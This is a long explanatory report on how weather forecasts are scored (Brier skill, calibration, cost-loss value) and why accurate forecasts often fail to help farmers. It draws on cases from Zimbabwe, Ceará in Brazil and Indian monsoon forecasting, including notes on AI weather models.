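# When accurate forecasts do not help farmers: the evidence and what it means for evaluating AI advice

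## How forecasts are scored and when they are worth something

Farmers who depend on rain spend much of their money before they know what the weather will do. They decide which crop to plant and on how much of their land, when to sow, and how much fertiliser to buy. Later in the season they decide on which days to irrigate, spray or harvest. Sowing is often the riskiest moment. Across much of India, a dry fortnight may follow a few showers in early June and kill the seed that sprouted. Farmers there need to know the date of monsoon onset, when continuous seasonal rain starts at their own location. Each decision needs a different lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the event it concerns. A day or two is enough for spraying, but sowing requires weeks and the choice of crop requires months.

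Until recently a good forecast required a national weather service, a supercomputer and a model built on the equations of physics. AI weather models, which learn from past weather data, have made forecasting much cheaper. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, report that freely available AI models match or beat the leading physical models on many measures while using a fraction of the computing power. Startups, app developers, academic groups and individual scientists now make forecasts for farmers. Established centres use AI models too. The 2026 edition of the *Forecaster User Guide* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) covers the centre's own AI model alongside its physical one. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, and many farmers can now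 also ask a chatbot questions.

Aitken and colleagues worry that the ministries and funders who pay for farm forecasts cannot tell good ones from bad, in which case cheap, poor forecasts will drive out the rest. Telling them apart requires knowing how forecasts are scored and how useful a forecast with a given score is to a farmer, which is a separate question.

### Probabilities, false alarms and calibration

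The simplest forecast is a yes or no, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. It can be wrong because an event happens that was not forecast (a miss) or because a forecast event does not happen (a false alarm). The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates this with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days, and on 38 of them it stays dry. Rain falls on 105 days, and the forecaster misses 23 of those. Overall, 83 percent of the forecasts are right, but a forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right 71 percent of the time.

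The 38 false alarms make up 32 percent of the rain forecasts but only 15 percent of the dry days. Meteorologists call the first figure the false alarm ratio and the second the false alarm rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A farmer who has just paid for a needless precaution will care about the false alarm ratio.

A probability forecast states the chance of an event, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. No single outcome can prove this forecast wrong, because a 30 percent chance allows for both rain and no rain. Checking such forecasts requires a long run of them. They are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that rain follows 30 percent of the "30 percent" forecasts, 70 percent of the "70 percent" forecasts and so on. Meteorologists often call this property reliability. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts produce apparent false alarms,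 because an event forecast at 70 percent fails to happen three times in ten.

Calibration alone is worth little, though. If a damaging dry spell follows sowing in half of all years in a district, a forecaster who announces "50 percent" every spring will be perfectly calibrated but will never tell a farmer anything new. These forecasts lack resolution, the ability to separate riskier years from safer ones.

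### Skill

The usual way to put both properties into one number is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecaster who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25, because p and o differ by one half every year and the square of one half is 0.25.

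Now suppose a better forecaster gives 30 percent in half of the years and 70 percent in the other half, and is calibrated. In a 30 percent year the average squared gap is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², which comes to 0.21. A 70 percent year gives the same, so the Brier score is 0.21. That is lower than 0.25, but the raw score is hard to read, partly because rare events make it easy to get a good one. Forecasters therefore report skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast:

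Skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the baseline)

A common baseline, or reference forecast, is climatology, which is based on the historical record. It could be, for example, the average date on which the rains begin. In the example above, climatology is a forecast of 50 percent every year, so the skill is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16 percent.

A third forecaster sorts the years as the second one does but is overconfident, giving 10 percent where the true risk is 30 and 90 percent where it is 70. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and skill is zero, the same as for the one who always gives 50 percent, though the third forecaster knows much more. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus the uncertainty of the event. For the calibrated forecaster the sum is 0 − 0.04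 + 0.25. For the overconfident one it is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25, so the penalty cancels the credit.

Both forecasters score 0.70 on another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing would score 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen year with a dry spell got a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen year without one, counting ties as half. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so AUC does not measure calibration. Glahn (2004), reviewing a textbook on verification, called this a major deficiency. It can also be useful, because a forecast that ranks years well but exaggerates can be corrected by someone with enough past data, who can relabel every 10% as 30% and every 90% as 70%.

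AI weather models often need their probabilities recalibrated. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested several on monsoon onset in India and found their raw probabilities generally too high. The models' ranking also depended on the score used. Over lead times of 1 to 30 days, ECMWF's physical model had a higher Brier skill than NeuralGCM, Google's part-physical AI model, but a lower AUC than both NeuralGCM and climatology. The test covered only the 2019 to 2024 seasons, with one onset a year at each place, so the exact ranking could change with more data.

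Skill also depends on the choice of baseline. Aitken and colleagues imagine an official who pays a startup millions for rain forecasts that beat climatology by 30 percent, without knowing that free models would have beaten climatology by 45 percent. Climatology can also be too easy a baseline because it ignores what farmers observe during the season. In late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the rains have not begun, whatever the average date. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures skill against an evolving-expectations baseline, which is climatology updated by what the farmer can see. For any skill figure, the relevant comparison is with what the farmer would have expected without the forecast.

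### Quality and value

All of these scores compare forecasts with the weather and include nothing about farmers. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three meanings of a "good" forecast. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster thinks. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what then happens. Value is the extra benefit people get by using the forecast to make decisions. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has very high quality but almost no value, because it doesn't change what anyone does.

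Murphy warned that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is not linear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if one measures quality by a single number. The cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century, is the simplest way to see why.

A farmer faces a possible loss L from some event and can avoid it by taking a precaution that costs C. If the event has probability q, doing nothing costs q × L on average, and the precaution costs C whatever happens. So the precaution pays when q is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. This ratio differs from farmer to farmer, so the probability at which it makes sense to act does too.

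The same calibrated forecaster gives 30 percent and 70 percent equally often. Asha, Bala and Chitra would each lose 5,000 rupees if a dry spell comes and they have taken no precaution. Asha's precaution costs 1,000 rupees, Bala's 2,500 and Chitra's 4,000, so their cost-loss ratios are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

Asha should take her precaution whenever the risk is above 20 percent. She takes it without a forecast, when the risk is 50 percent, and with one, when the risk is either 30 or 70 percent, so the forecast does not change her costs. Chitra should act only above 80 percent, so she never does, with or without the forecast. The forecast does help Bala. Without it, taking the precaution and skipping it both cost him 2,500 rupees a year on average. With it, he takes the precaution in the 70 percent years, for 2,500 rupees, and skips it in the 30 percent years, when his average loss is 1,500. His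 average cost falls to 2,000 rupees a year, a saving of 500. A perfect forecast would have saved him 1,250.

Forecasters with the same skill can also help different farmers. Suppose another forecaster, again perfectly calibrated, gives 10 percent in one year out of five and 60 percent in the other four. The Brier score is 0.21 and the skill 16 percent, as before. But Asha now gains, because she can safely skip her precaution in the 10 percent years. The table adds the overconfident forecaster and assumes that the farmers take every probability at face value.

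| Forecast | Brier skill | Asha's average saving (rupees a year) | Bala's | Chitra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 70 percent, calibrated | 16% | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 10 or 60 percent, calibrated | 16% | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 or 90 percent, true risk 30 or 70 | 0% | −250 | 500 | −250 |

In the last row, Bala does as well as he did with the calibrated forecast, because the exaggeration never moves the stated risk across his threshold. Asha and Chitra would both have been better off with no forecast. Asha drops her precaution when the true risk is 30 percent, and Chitra pays for hers when it is 70 percent. Calibration matters most to people whose thresholds lie between the true risk and the stated one, and the forecaster usually doesn't know who they are.

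Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that the Brier skill score equals the share of the possible savings that a population of users would realise if their cost-loss ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, such a population would get 16 percent of what a perfect forecast could save them. But real users' ratios are not spread evenly. The studies that Richardson collects put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchardist with a ratio of 0.05 should protect the trees when the risk is 10 percent, even though the protection will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

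The headline score can be a very poor guide to a forecast's value for users like these. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, more than 20 millimetres in a day, had a Brier skill of only 6 percent in the winter of 2001–02, but users with low cost-loss ratios could still get up to about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast. With forecasts of ordinary rain from a single model run, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40 percent of the possible value, and those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting points, benefited a much wider range of users.

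The value of AI forecasts also depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single AI forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead has value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and an AI ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI ensemble with ECMWF's physical ensemble on European temperatures in 2021. At 15 days the two ensembles' standard scores were nearly equal. The researchers then simulated growers deciding whether to protect plants from frost. Using the AI ensemble led to costs up to 15 percent lower for hardy plants, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11 percent higher for sensitive plants. The researchers invented the cost functions and no real growers took part, so the percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The reversal is more interesting because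 the standard scores did not indicate it.

The cost-loss model assumes that the precaution removes the whole loss and that the farmer cares only about average income. Poor farmers often care more about avoiding a ruinous year. In their paper on monsoon forecasts, Aitken and colleagues point out that such a farmer may respond to a dry forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal season. This choice lowers the farmer's average income but still leaves the farmer better off. The model also assumes that people receive the forecast and use it perfectly. In *Weather service chain analysis*, Perrels, Nurmi and Nurmi (2012) think that only aviation and sea navigation come close enough to those conditions for the model to apply directly.

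### The steps from skill to benefit

Perrels and his colleagues at the Finnish Meteorological Institute proposed modelling the path from forecast to benefit as a chain of six or seven steps. Each step preserves some fraction of the possible benefit, and the fractions multiply, so six steps that each preserve 80 percent leave about 26 percent. By this method, the realised benefit of weather information for Finnish road users was about 36 million euros a year, or 14 percent of its potential. Better accuracy alone would have added at most 3 million, because most of the gain would have been lost at later steps. Investment in accuracy returned more when access to the information and people's ability to respond to it improved at the same time.

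The Finnish figures are exploratory and concern drivers, not farmers. The multiplication is also a simplification, since the people who understand a forecast may well be the same people who can afford to act on it. Still, it is hard to dispute that one weak step can waste the work put into all the others. In a collection of case studies, the American Meteorological Society likewise suggests that money spent on communication may bring more benefit than money spent on accuracy.

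For a farmer the steps are roughly these:

1. The forecast is about the quantity the decision turns on. Several leading AI models predict a little rain on days that turn out completely dry. That hardly hurts their average error in rainfall, but Aitken and colleagues, in their proposed standards for farm forecasts, describe how it could ruin advice on harvesting, with twice as many wet days forecast as really occur and few dry days left to work in.

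2. The message arrives in time. If the decision is which seed to buy, the forecast has to come before the farmer goes to buy it.

3. The farmer understands it. People may take "a 90 percent chance of rain" to mean a great deal of rain, and pay to protect against a flood when a drizzle would have made the forecast correct.

4. The farmer believes it. "A good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast," as ECMWF tells the meteorologists who use its products. Belief is a matter of degree, and a farmer with a firm prior belief (whatever he or she expected before the forecast came) may move only part of the way.

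5. The farmer can act. That may take cash, seed, water or labour at the right moment. A warning of a dry spell does little for a household that has already sown and has no well.

6. The action pays. With the forecast of 30 or 70 percent, Asha and Chitra fail here with everything else in order, because neither number changes what they should do. The payoff can also be nearly flat, as it often is for nitrogen fertiliser on maize, where a farmer can miss the best dose by a fair margin and lose very little.

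## Drought forecasts in Zimbabwe and northeast Brazil

Some of the first forecasts that governments gave to poor farmers covered a whole rainy season. They were based largely on El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and tends to bring drought to southern Africa and northeast Brazil. The warming builds up slowly, so forecasters who see it in June can estimate the chances of a wet or dry season starting in October or later. In Zimbabwe, the El Niño cycle can explain more than 60 percent of the variation in maize yields, according to a Boston University press release that NASA Earth Observatory (2005) republished.

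During the 1990s, Zimbabwe and the Brazilian state of Ceará tried to use drought forecasts. Many farmers in both places came to blame the forecasters for lost harvests, although the forecasts were often better than their reputation.

A seasonal outlook gives probabilities for three categories of total rainfall, but no dates. Forecasters take a run of past seasons, such as the thirty from 1961 to 1990, and call the driest ten below normal, the wettest ten above normal and the other ten near normal. Someone who knows nothing about the coming season should give each category 33 percent, which is the climatology baseline. Most seasons in the below-normal third are not disasters.

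### Zimbabwe, 1997–98

By the middle of 1997 a very strong El Niño was under way. Governments in southern Africa had been receiving competing forecasts, so in September their weather services met with climate scientists in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on one. *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño* (Orlove and Tosteson, 1999) describes the meeting as the world's first regional climate outlook forum.

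The forum's experts were cautious in their statement (NOAA 1997). They expected rainfall from December to March to tend towards below normal in the south of the region, and possibly to be well below normal over South Africa, southern Mozambique, Lesotho and Swaziland. They did not know how far north the very dry area would extend, and they said the outlook applied only to whole seasons and large areas. Anthony Patt, who later ran a study in Zimbabwe, reports in an article published by Tudor Rose that they gave the country's January to March rains a 50 percent chance of being below normal, 35 percent near normal and 15 percent above normal.

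The forecasters gave Zimbabwe a one in two chance of a season in the driest third, up from the usual one in three. The press reported the "mother of all El Niños" and warned of catastrophic crop failures. Many farmers understood that there would be no rain at all. The Insider, a Zimbabwean newsletter, reported at about that time that some people expected near-normal rain from December while others expected it to be below normal "by as much as 57 percent". That figure looks like a probability mistaken for an amount.

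Officials were slow to respond at first, but in early October the government's early warning unit issued drought warnings and firmly advised farmers to plant early, choose drought-tolerant and fast-maturing varieties, save water and prepare to sell animals. Early planting was hard that year because widespread planting rains began only in mid-November, according to *Zimbabwe*, a bulletin from FAO, the United Nations food agency. Roger Blench and Zoe Marriage wrote the following year, in a paper for ODI, a London development institute, that governments find uncertainty awkward and often present weather information as far more certain than the data warrant.

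Banks lent less because they worried that farmers would not repay. Many smallholders planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and some because they could not get credit. Orlove and Tosteson estimate that communal farmers (smallholders on communal land) planted 20 to 30 percent less land than average and that their yields fell by about 40 percent. If the yield figure is per hectare, these farmers harvested less than half their usual crop.

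Patt puts the summer rains in the near-normal range, but Orlove and Tosteson report that the season's rainfall was 70 to 75 percent of average and very unevenly distributed. November was wet, the critical month of December was very dry, January had very heavy rain, February was below normal, March was wet and April had almost no rain. The two accounts are compatible if Patt means January to March, the period of the forecast. Either way, the drought was milder than that of 1991–92. Unusually warm seas near southern Africa and other abnormal regional conditions probably weakened El Niño's usual effect that year. These outcomes do not prove that a 50 percent forecast was wrong.

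It is impossible to say how much of the lost harvest the forecast caused. The dry December would have reduced the harvest anyway. The drought-tolerant varieties yield less, and farmers bought fewer inputs. FAO's *Zimbabwe* bulletin of February 1998 attributed the smaller planted area to the late rains and "repeated drought warning", and added that the January rains had improved crops in the south. The large commercial farmers had the same forecasts, which some got directly from foreign websites. They planted early, changed crops and stored fodder, and had fairly minor losses. Some smallholders who planted early also got adequate yields.

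Many others felt cheated. A leader of the Zimbabwe Farmers' Union, which represents smallholders, spoke of "overwhelming panic in the farming fraternity". Communal farmers said they would have done better with advice to stagger their planting dates. That advice would have been sensible, because staggered planting protects against a dry month whenever it comes, and a forecast of the season's total rainfall does not show when that will be.

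### The workshops

Patt's article for Tudor Rose lists six obstacles to subsistence farmers using forecasts. Most correspond to steps between a skillful forecast and a benefit to farmers. Farmers may distrust the forecasters, misread the probabilities, hear the forecast only after they have bought their seed, or find that the local shop does not stock the right variety. A national forecast may be too coarse for one village. Farmers may also doubt that the forecast is a legitimate basis for action, either because it seems to displace the village's own ways of predicting rain or because it seems to serve people such as the bankers who restricted credit.

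Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata first tested whether farmers could work with probabilities. Almost 100 farmers from seven communities bet on a modified roulette wheel. In one game, the wheel was half red and half green. A winning bet paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars on red and 3 on green, so the best strategy was to bet on green every time. In the first five rounds, almost everyone put some bets on red. By the end of the session, almost half of the players bet only on green. Close to 60 percent of the women did so, and a little over 30 percent of the men.

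In another game, closer to farming, the researchers marked part of the wheel "good rains" and the rest "drought". A bet on maize paid 5 dollars for good rains and nothing for drought, while a bet on millet paid 3 dollars for good rains and 2 for drought. If p is the chance of drought, maize earns 5 × (1 − p) on average and millet earns 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, so the two are equal when p is one half. Players changed their bets when the researchers changed the size of the drought area. With these payoffs, a farmer in 1997 who read the 50 percent as a chance of complete crop failure would have earned the same on average from either crop. A cautious farmer would still have chosen millet. But many below-normal seasons produce some maize, so the case for switching was weaker than in the game, and nothing in the forecast justified leaving fields empty.

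The team then held workshops each year from 2000 to 2004 in four farming communities, inviting about 50 farmers to each. The farmers first compared the last forecast with the rain that had fallen and the crops that had done well, then described their own signs for the coming season. The researchers presented the new forecast, only days old, answered questions and used local records to convert it into amounts of rain. Extension officers, the government's farm advisers, discussed seeds and planting dates suited to the forecast. Other farmers could hear the same forecast on the radio.

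Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) published the results in *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*, and Patt's article for Tudor Rose gives the numbers. The survey collected valid data from 495 households on planting decisions and yields for the 2003 and 2004 harvests. The team compared each farmer's yield with that farmer's own estimates for past years.

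| Season | Rain | Harvest advantage of farmers who said they had used the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Below normal | 3.6% (not statistically significant) |
| 2003–04 | Near normal | 18.7% (significant at the 90% level) |
| Both | | 9.4% (significant at the 95% level) |

The workshops led many more people to use the forecast. A majority of those who attended said they had changed a decision because of it, compared with roughly 10 percent of those who had only heard it elsewhere. The Boston University release instead gives these figures as two-thirds and none, and IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005) gives 57 percent of "the farmers", without making clear which ones. The 57 percent would fit Patt's account if it refers to those who attended.

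The harvest figures are less secure because they compare farmers who said they had used the forecast with farmers who had not, and the farmers chose their own group. The press release wrongly presents the 9.4 percent as the advantage of those who attended a workshop. According to the release, the team invited farmers at random, but that does not remove the problem, because the comparison is not between invited and uninvited farmers. Attendance was not random in practice either. In two of the four communities, those who came were unusually good farmers, and Patt left both communities out when he compared attendees' use of the forecast with that of other farmers.

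Self-selection may explain some of the harvest gap. Comparing farmers with their own past harvests removes much of this problem because it accounts for those who always do well, but it does not remove differences that vary from year to year. A household with cash and healthy oxen in a particular year can buy different seed and plant on time, and will probably harvest more with or without a forecast. The gap was small in the dry year and large in the normal one, which could equally be because farmers who heard that the rains would be normal planted higher-yielding varieties or because better-equipped households gain more when there is enough water. The team that ran the workshops also asked the farmers afterwards whether they had used the forecast and how much they had harvested, so some may have given the answers they thought the team wanted.

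Comparing everyone invited to a workshop with everyone not invited would have avoided most of this, but it would also have measured a smaller effect. If the forecast caused the whole 9.4 percent difference, and a workshop raised the share of farmers using the forecast from 10 to a little over 50 percent, the average harvest of those attending would rise by about 4 percent. That may still justify a few hours of talk, but it is hard to detect with a few hundred households reporting their own yields.

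Both forecasts also turned out broadly right, so the study provides little evidence about seasons like 1997–98, when the most likely category did not occur and farmers who had acted on the forecast lost by doing so. There is good evidence that discussion gets farmers to use forecasts. The evidence that they then harvest more is encouraging, but self-selection could explain some or all of the larger harvests.

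### Ceará

The government of Ceará issued forecasts and also used them to decide when farmers would get seed. Its weather agency, Funceme, began in 1972 as a cloud-seeding programme, which it abandoned in the 1980s for forecasting and water management. From 1989 it worked with the state's rural development department on a programme called *Hora de Plantar*, or "planting time". Poor farmers registered and received high-quality seed in return for a share of the harvest. The state held the seed back until the department, on Funceme's advice, declared it was time to plant. By 1992 the programme had separate planting dates for particular crops in many small zones.

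The programme seemed to work very well at first. In December 1991 Funceme forecast a drought, and the governor toured the state urging farmers to plant suitable crops. Rainfall in 1992 was 73 percent of average, and grain production fell by 18 percent. In 1987, with 70 percent of average rainfall and no forecast in use, production had fallen by 85 percent. The contrast made Funceme famous, but it covers only two seasons, and seasons with the same total rainfall can have very different dry spells. Orlove and Tosteson report that some observers also dispute the figures, because many farmers plant seed saved from their last harvest and did not depend on the programme.

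Funceme then forecast normal rains for 1993, and a drought followed. People close to the agency told the researchers that its own forecasters had expected much less rain, and that senior officials feared a second drought forecast would hurt a governor facing re-election. Orlove and Tosteson find this plausible but note that forecast uncertainty may also have played a part. For 1995 the agency first predicted drought and later softened the forecast, but people remembered the first prediction. Rain was moderate, and some farmers blamed Funceme for the income they had lost by planting lower-yielding, drought-resistant crops.

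Later forecasts were better, but by then few people listened. In 1997 Funceme predicted a poor season, the rains began early and well, and critics attacked the agency. The rains stopped in mid-season, as the forecast had implied, but the criticism persisted. In 1998 Funceme predicted drought again. Some rain had already fallen, and the state's "rain prophets", who forecast from signs such as the flowering of trees, expected a normal year. Farmers wanted to plant with the first rains, so the rural development department released the seed without waiting for Funceme's approval. The drought was one of the most severe in years. Bean and maize production fell by 70 percent and rice by 50 percent.

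Linking seed to the forecast had also done harm. In *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, Lemos, Nelson and colleagues report a 1998 survey of 484 farming families in six areas with different climates. Nearly all the families knew of Funceme and followed its forecasts, and many believed that the forecast was the reason they could get neither seed nor credit. To many rural people, forecasting the climate seemed the same as influencing it, and officials' early statements had done little to correct this.

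Most families could have done little even with a perfect forecast. The researchers put 60 percent of households in their most vulnerable category. A rancher might move cattle to a wetter state, and a farmer with irrigation could change crops, but the poorest had no "drought technology". They also needed to know how the rain would be spread over the season, since crops can fail even in a year with average total rainfall (people in the region call this a "green drought"). Lemos, Finan and colleagues (2002), in *The use of seasonal climate forecasting in policymaking*, conclude that the forecasts were not skilful enough to meet the needs of farmers and policymakers, and that people had distorted, misread and politically manipulated the forecasts. The best users were public bodies such as the water managers and the civil defence agency, which could prepare for a drought on behalf of many people.

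The state eventually stopped tying the release of seed and credit to the forecast, so farmers could decide for themselves when to plant. Funceme sent its scientists to rural areas and worked with extension officers on explaining forecasts. But it also replaced press interviews with press releases and put its forecasts in technical, probabilistic language. The wording conveyed uncertainty more accurately and made the agency harder to blame, though fewer people could understand it.

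### Who pays for a wrong forecast

A missed drought can be a disaster for a government. In 1991–92 Zimbabwe exported grain, ran out, and paid about four times as much to import the same quantity. After that, a ministry has good reason to warn early and loudly, since farmers suffer most of the harm from a false alarm. In Ceará, according to people inside the agency, politics pushed the forecast away from drought, because the warning would have lost votes. Local leaders there often benefited politically from droughts, and none of the six local authorities that Lemos and colleagues studied prepared for the one in 1998.

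Some people profit from news of a possible drought. In the first week of September 1997, the share price of National Foods, a Zimbabwean milling company, rose by 19 percent while the industrial index fell. The Insider attributed the rise to talk of drought.

A false alarm leaves a smallholder with a poor harvest in a decent year, and a missed drought may leave no harvest at all. In a later briefing for ODI, Blench (1999) points out that large farms have the cash to get through a wrong forecast and small ones usually do not. He expects particular harm when small farmers trust a "good year" forecast too much and spend heavily on bought inputs and on crop varieties that need fertiliser.

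A drought forecast can lead a bank to stop lending. If a bank earns 20 dollars on a 100-dollar loan after a decent season and loses 30 after a dry one (the numbers are invented), lending is profitable as long as the chance of a dry season is below 40 percent. At the usual 33 percent, the bank makes about 3 dollars a loan on average. At 50 percent, it loses 5, so it stops lending. The bank uses the forecast correctly and benefits from it. But a farmer who wants to switch to drought-tolerant seed may need a loan to buy it just when the bank has stopped lending. In half of the years with such a forecast, the farmer goes without credit even though the season turns out to be decent.

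A forecast can therefore be calibrated, timely and well understood and still leave the farmer worse off, because somebody else acted on it first. The bank's fear is reasonable. After the El Niño drought of 2023–24, Zimbabwean farmers could not repay their loans, and a committee on the drought urged lenders to roll the debts over, allAfrica reported. Explaining the forecast better to farmers would not stop lenders from acting on it. The state of Ceará could separate its own seed and credit programmes from the forecast by decree, but private banks will use any information that affects repayment. Someone else would have to take on part of the risk, for example through crop insurance or a guarantee on loans for drought-tolerant seed.

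### How outlooks are issued today

Regional forums spread quickly from southern Africa to other parts of the tropics, and the three categories remain the usual format. Forecasters now rely less on discussion among experts. Funceme adopted an objective system in 2012, according to an article on the anthropology blog CASTAC (2023). The agency runs its own atmospheric model and has rerun it for 1981 to 2010, so forecasters can check calibration by comparing its predictions for those years with the rain that fell. Funceme gives probabilities for rainfall over three months. The seed programme also continues, and the Government of Ceará's *Projeto Hora de Plantar XXXVIII* (2025) describes its 38th edition.

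In southern Africa, national weather services still turn the regional outlook into forecasts for their own countries. With another El Niño threatening in 2026, Zimbabwe's service asked the public to wait for its official forecast before making final farming or financial decisions, according to Business Times' *El Niño threat raises drought fears*. The article puts the historical chance of below-normal rain in El Niño years at 65 percent, so about a third of those years have had normal or above-normal rain.

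PICSA, a method developed at the University of Reading, continues the idea behind the workshops. UNDP's *Empowering Farmers with PICSA for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes its use in southern Zimbabwe, where farmers look at historical climate data and seasonal forecasts alongside what they know of their own land. Trust and understanding are still problems. For *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households* (2019), Grey surveyed 217 households in one Zimbabwean district. Most had access to the seasonal forecast, and almost half of respondents got it by radio, but some households found it unreliable, inaccurate or hard to understand. Some used indigenous knowledge.

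## India's national monsoon forecast and local decisions

The India Meteorological Department, the government's weather service, has forecast the monsoon every year since 1895. The two forecasts that get most of the attention are the total nationwide rainfall from June to September, as a percentage of the long-period average, and the date the monsoon will reach Kerala, the state at India's southwestern tip. A farmer in central India cannot work out from either forecast when to sow.

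The India Meteorological Department publishes its seasonal forecast in mid-April and updates it at the end of May. *Ist Stage Forecast For the Southwest Monsoon Seasonal Rainfall* (2026) gives the long-period average seasonal rainfall, for 1971 to 2020, as 87 centimetres. With the April forecast, the Ministry of Earth Sciences (2026) released a map of the chances of below-normal, normal and above-normal rain, the same three categories as in the southern African outlooks. White areas are places where the model gives no signal. In May the department adds forecasts for four large regions and for the monsoon core zone, where most rain-fed farming takes place.

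All of these are totals for four months, and a season with an average total can easily begin with a dry June.

The Kerala forecast predicts when the monsoon will arrive, but only in Kerala. Vikaspedia's *South west monsoon updates*, a page on a government information portal, gives the usual arrival date there as 1 June, with a standard deviation of about 7 days. The monsoon then takes more than five weeks to cover the rest of the country. It tends to advance in bursts and stalls, so the Kerala date has little correlation with onset elsewhere. Even a perfect forecast for Kerala would be of little use to a farmer more than a thousand kilometres to the north.

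### Which farmers use the seasonal forecast

The forecast of total seasonal rainfall could still help farmers decide how much to spend, because fertiliser and good seed pay off better in a wet year. Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) asked in *Forecasting Profitability* whether Indian farmers change their spending when the department's forecast changes, and whether they profit from doing so.

The data come from two surveys that followed the same farmers over time. The smaller one, by the crop research institute ICRISAT, covered 477 farmers from 2005 to 2011 in six villages, four in Maharashtra and two in Andhra Pradesh. It included daily rainfall for each village and detailed records of what farmers spent at each stage of the season. The other covered 2,219 farmers across 17 states, with monthly rainfall from 212 villages for 1999 to 2006.

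Rosenzweig and Udry measured skill as the correlation between the department's forecast for a region and the rain that fell in a village from July to September. This measure differs from percentage improvement over a baseline, but a score of zero has a similar meaning, since a farmer would do as well to assume average rain. The correlation was 0.27 in the Maharashtra villages and was not positive in the Andhra Pradesh villages. Across the national survey it was 0.13, though it reached 0.77 in one village.

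Distance explains much of the difference. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, compared monthly rainfall in 36 villages and found that the correlation between two villages' rainfall fell below 0.5 once they were more than 100 kilometres apart. The department's regions are many times larger than that, so even a perfect regional forecast would poorly predict rainfall in many villages.

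The figures for single villages are unreliable because each comes from only seven or eight seasons. With eight seasons, a forecast with no skill would show a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 almost half the time. Rosenzweig and Udry accept that some of the variation could be noise, but the high correlations cluster in broad areas, and farmers' behaviour fits the pattern.

In the 2019 paper, which used data from 20 ICRISAT villages, farmers outside Andhra Pradesh spent 3.2 percent more on planting for every percentage point that the forecast rose. In Andhra Pradesh the increase was 0.65 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In the national survey, farmers did not respond to the forecast in districts where it had no skill, while in districts with some skill, planting expenditure rose on average by 5.2 percent for each point. This is better evidence than the contrast between states,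 which could differ in many other ways. The response remained when the researchers allowed for differences in soil, rainfall, access to banks and rice growing.

In *Forecasting Profitability*, their revision of the first paper, Rosenzweig and Udry (2014) also found that farmers with more irrigated land responded less to a skilful forecast. This makes sense because they have less to lose from a dry season.

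So farmers seem to know roughly how good the forecast is where they live, though the researchers leave open how farmers learn this. Low use of a forecast is therefore not always a failure of trust or communication. The correlation between forecast and rain was above zero in only 39 of the 97 districts with complete data. In the other 58, a campaign to build trust might have persuaded people to spend money because of a forecast that did not predict their rain.

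It is harder to find out whether farmers gain by responding. As with the Zimbabwean workshops, those who spend more in a given year may already be better off that year. Rosenzweig and Udry avoided this problem by using only the changes in spending that followed changes in the forecast. The department bases its forecast on factors such as snow cover and conditions over the Indian Ocean, which don't depend on any one household's circumstances. If, after accounting for actual rainfall, the forecast affects profits only by changing what farmers spend, then the accompanying changes in profits show the return on that spending.

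The return on extra planting spending varied widely from year to year. The average farmer spent about 12,000 rupees on planting. In the 2014 version of the paper, another 10,000 rupees would have added about 10,000 to profits in the driest year on record in the villages and more than 50,000 in the wettest. Farmers spent far less than would have maximised their average profits, as one would expect of people without insurance.

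The researchers then simulated a better forecast for Aurepalle, one of the Andhra Pradesh villages. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.45, the highest in any ICRISAT village, increased average profits by 6 percent. Rainfall insurance increased them by 3 percent. But in 14 percent of years, the farmer with the better forecast earned less than he would have with none, because the forecast wrongly predicted good rain.

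The effect on risk is less clear. The 2013 version concludes that skilful forecasts make farmers' profits more variable, but the 2014 version concludes that they make profits less variable.

### When everyone gets the same forecast

A farmer's neighbours and labourers hear the department's forecast when the farmer does. In Zimbabwe, banks also acted on the forecast, and farmers lost credit. In India, Rosenzweig and Udry found a similar effect on the labour market.

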